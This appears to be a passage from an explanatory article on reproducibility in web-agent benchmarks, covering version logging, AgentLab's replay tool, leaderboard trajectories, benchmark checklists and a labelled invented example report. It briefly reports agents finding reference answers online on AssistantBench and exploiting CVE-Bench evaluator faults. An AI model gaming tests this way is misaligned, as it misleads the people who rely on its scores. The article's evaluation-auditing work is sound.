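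A paper must record which version of the benchmark it used, but this is easy to overlook. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena Verified for its reproducibility and mentions that the benchmark's data is version-controlled, but its description of the benchmark doesn't say which version it used.

### How AgentLab helps to find what changed

AgentLab automatically saves the versions of the benchmark and the software packages, the exact revision of the code, the operating system and the time of the test. With one command, a user can also add the agent's name, the software versions and the score to a shared table called the reproducibility journal, so that later users can compare their own results with it.

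BrowserGym's public leaderboard has a column for reproduced results. If other people repeat a test, the leaderboard shows the range of their scores beside the original score. Showing both is more useful than replacing the original score, because readers can see whether an agent's results have drifted.

A version log narrows down the possible causes of a difference in scores. If the logs for two tests differ only in the Playwright version, Playwright is an obvious candidate. But the log can't show that Playwright caused the difference, and it misses unannounced changes, such as an update to a commercial model.

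To find changes in the websites, a user can turn to AgentLab's replay tool, ReproducibilityAgent. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues designed it for runs of AgentLab's standard agent, and it works as follows:

1. The user resets the site and selects the old run.
2. The tool opens the same task and builds the prompt that the agent would receive for the first page.
3. It performs the first action from the old run, whatever the new page shows.
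4. It builds the next prompt, performs the next action, and continues in this way through the old run.
5. AgentLab displays the old and new prompts side by side and marks the differences.

The prompts contain the page text, so a changed price or a missing button shows up as a difference. The model doesn't choose actions during the replay, so it can't have caused the difference.

The earliest difference between the old run and the replay is usually the most informative. Suppose the agent clicked a button numbered element 1582 in the old run, and the new page has one extra link near the top. That button may now be element 1583, so the replay clicks on something else and ends up on a different page. Every later prompt will then differ only because of that one link.

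| First difference in the replay | Where to look |
|---|---|
| An extra post, order or repository | The reset |
| An error message or a half-loaded page | The server and the connection |
| The same text with different element numbers | The browser or harness version |
| A different date, or results that depend on the date | The server's clock |
| No difference, but a different verdict | The evaluator |

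These are only starting points, since a half-loaded page, for example, can also be the harness's fault.

The replay needs the original run's files, so it can't help with a paper that published only a percentage. It also compares only what was in the prompts. If the agent worked from text, the comparison might miss a button that had moved behind a pop-up, even though clicking it would fail.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues don't report using the tool to investigate why GPT-4o scored higher than in the earlier WebArena test. If the files from the older runs were compatible, replaying some of those runs could have shown whether the sites had changed between the two tests.

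### Do WebArena's leaderboard entries include trajectories?

Since September 2024, WebArena's public leaderboard has required each new entry to include raw trajectories. Most developers appear to have complied. Of the 15 full-benchmark entries dated September 2024 or later, 14 have a link or other entry in the trajectory column, compared with 5 of the 26 older ones. The exception, Agent Workflow Memory, dates from the month the rule began.

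One of the 14 links seems to be wrong. The entry for DeepSky Agent links to the trajectories of a rival system from GBOX AI. This may be a copying error, but Steel.dev also found no separate public source for DeepSky's result.

Even with the right files, outsiders may be unable to check a score. In *How to identify task success/failure in the released leaderboard trajectories?*, the GitHub user ojipadeson reported finding no field in the published files that showed whether each run had passed. The user also estimated that evaluators need the live website for about half of the tasks, so the files alone wouldn't be enough to score them.

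Some trajectories also lack screenshots. This is one reason *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, used new recordings, including 599 WebArena runs, instead of the leaderboard's files. The leaderboard's rule doesn't explicitly require screenshots, and text-only agents don't need them. But screenshots make it much easier for a person to see whether a form was complete or a click had any effect.

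Nobody appears to have published a rescoring of the leaderboard. Rescoring would be fairly easy for tasks that ask for an answer, because a group could run the evaluator on the last message in each trajectory. For tasks that change a site, the group would have to reset the site, replay each agent's recorded actions and then run the evaluator, which would take a lot of work because the agents save their actions in different formats. WebArena Verified's evaluators wouldn't help, because they need a network trace and an answer in a fixed format, and the older agents didn't have to produce either.

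The rule also doesn't cover the three highest-scoring systems on Steel.dev's tracker, because they aren't on the official leaderboard, whose newest entries date from October 2025. Trajectories for two of them, OpAgent and ColorBrowserAgent, are public anyway. For the top-scoring system, WebTactix, Steel.dev lists public code but doesn't mention trajectories.

Trajectories are valuable when someone reviews them. Lù and colleagues compared automatic and expert verdicts on 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks. The reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* had better records, including the page's text and screenshots from before and after each action. They recorded a rule and supporting evidence for each verdict they overturned, so that another reviewer could dispute a particular correction. They recommend publishing the original and corrected scores together.

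Even a complete set of trajectories can't show that a group published all its attempts. A group could run each task three times and release only the best run, and the files would look like those from a single attempt. Gaps between start times might reveal unpublished runs, but readers mostly have to trust the group's statement of how many runs it made.

### Does a checklist improve the results?

The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* includes 13 items on reporting. They cover, for example, whether a benchmark's developers publish its data and code, give confidence intervals, report a human score and test an agent that does nothing. WebArena satisfies six of the 13. Its developers publish its tasks and evaluators and report a human score, but not confidence intervals or a score for an agent that does nothing. None of the ten benchmarks that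 Zhu and colleagues assessed satisfies all 13.

Some of the marks are questionable. WebArena passes the item on clearing leftover data because it uses containers, but the item calls for a clean start before each task, and WebArena's official procedure resets the sites only after all 812 tasks. In their main text, Zhu and colleagues call WebArena's language-model judge unvalidated, but in their detailed assessment they give WebArena the point for validating it. Two careful people could therefore reach different totals with the same checklist.

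The checklist is also mainly for people who build benchmarks. Under its reporting items, a group that tests an agent doesn't have to state its reset schedule, task order or restarts.

The best evidence that the checklist can change results comes from CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One evaluator counted an attack as successful whenever a command to pause the database appeared in the log, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this mistake overstated performance by 32.5%. Another fault let agents contact a server directly when they were supposed to make the website do it, and correcting this lowered success rates by 10%.

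These are large effects, but some of the same researchers had developed CVE-Bench and were still working on it, so they might have found the faults without a checklist. A better test would give the checklist to some teams of reviewers and not to others, and compare how many faults each team found.

Zhu and colleagues also show that fuller reporting can make a ranking less certain. They adjusted the scores on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, using an estimate that 11.65% of its reference answers were wrong, and added confidence intervals. The top entry could then have ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th.

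Their adjustment is too simple, though. If *e* is the share of wrong reference answers and *p* is the reported score, they estimate the true score as

**(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)**

An agent can disagree with a wrong reference answer and still be wrong. Correcting a score by reversing the verdict on every task with a wrong reference answer can therefore introduce new errors. Reviewing a sample of runs would give a better correction.

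### Running every agent centrally

A leaderboard can avoid many differences between groups by running all the agents itself. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks through one harness. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and they published all the logs. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models with the same agent code.

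The leaderboard's nine benchmarks don't include WebArena. Its web benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA, use the live web, so two models may see different pages even when a central harness runs both.

The review of the logs may be the most useful part for checking scores. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the logs of four benchmarks for suspicious behaviour, and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. They found that one of the agents for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. The agent came from the benchmark's official code. They removed its results, but had already paid for the runs.

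In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent had located the reference answer online. Across three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. The obstacle may not have caused the failure each time, but a success rate alone does not show that it occurred.

A central leaderboard still depends on the companies that supply the models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing its name. Services that resell access to models may also supply compressed versions under the same name. A paper should therefore state the model's name, who supplied it and when the test took place.

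### An example of a minimal report

The run reported below is invented, including its agent, model and results, but the version of WebArena Verified is real.

| Entry | Invented report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | TestAgent 0.4 with Model X, version of 15 September 2026, from the developer's own service; tested 9–13 November | The provider may change the model |
| Harness | BrowserGym, code revision 7c2e91a; 30 steps per task; page text only; no tips about the sites | These settings affect the score |
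| Tasks and evaluator | WebArena Verified 1.2.3; both checksums in the result files | Identifies the exact test |
| Site images | Five images, downloaded 3 November; digests in the code repository | Later images may differ |
| Hosting and latency | One cloud server in the same region as the harness; median page load 0.9 seconds; 6 server errors | Exposes slow or failing sites |
| Outside access | Blocked; map search tested with three places | Prevents outside lookups and catches a broken map |
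| Reset schedule | All sites before each full run; new browser profile for each task | Shows what could carry over |
| Order and parallelism | In order of task number, one at a time | Earlier tasks can affect later ones |
| Tasks dropped | 23 that need Wikipedia, because the download failed; decided before testing; 789 remain | Explains the denominator |
| Restarts | 14 of 2,367 task attempts, for 11 browser crashes and 3 model-server failures; rule fixed in advance; no site reset | Shows whether failures got a second chance |
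| Attempts | Three full runs, with 521, 530 and 515 passes; no unpublished runs | Shows the variation and rules out picking the best run |
| Score and interval | Average pass@1 of 66.2%; 95% interval 61.5–70.9%, allowing for shared templates | Shows the uncertainty |
| Possible score on all 812 tasks | 64.3–67.1% | Accounts for the dropped tasks |
| Verdicts changed by hand | None | Otherwise readers need both scores |
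| Published files | Answers, network traces and trajectories from all three runs, including the 14 interrupted attempts | Lets others rescore the runs |
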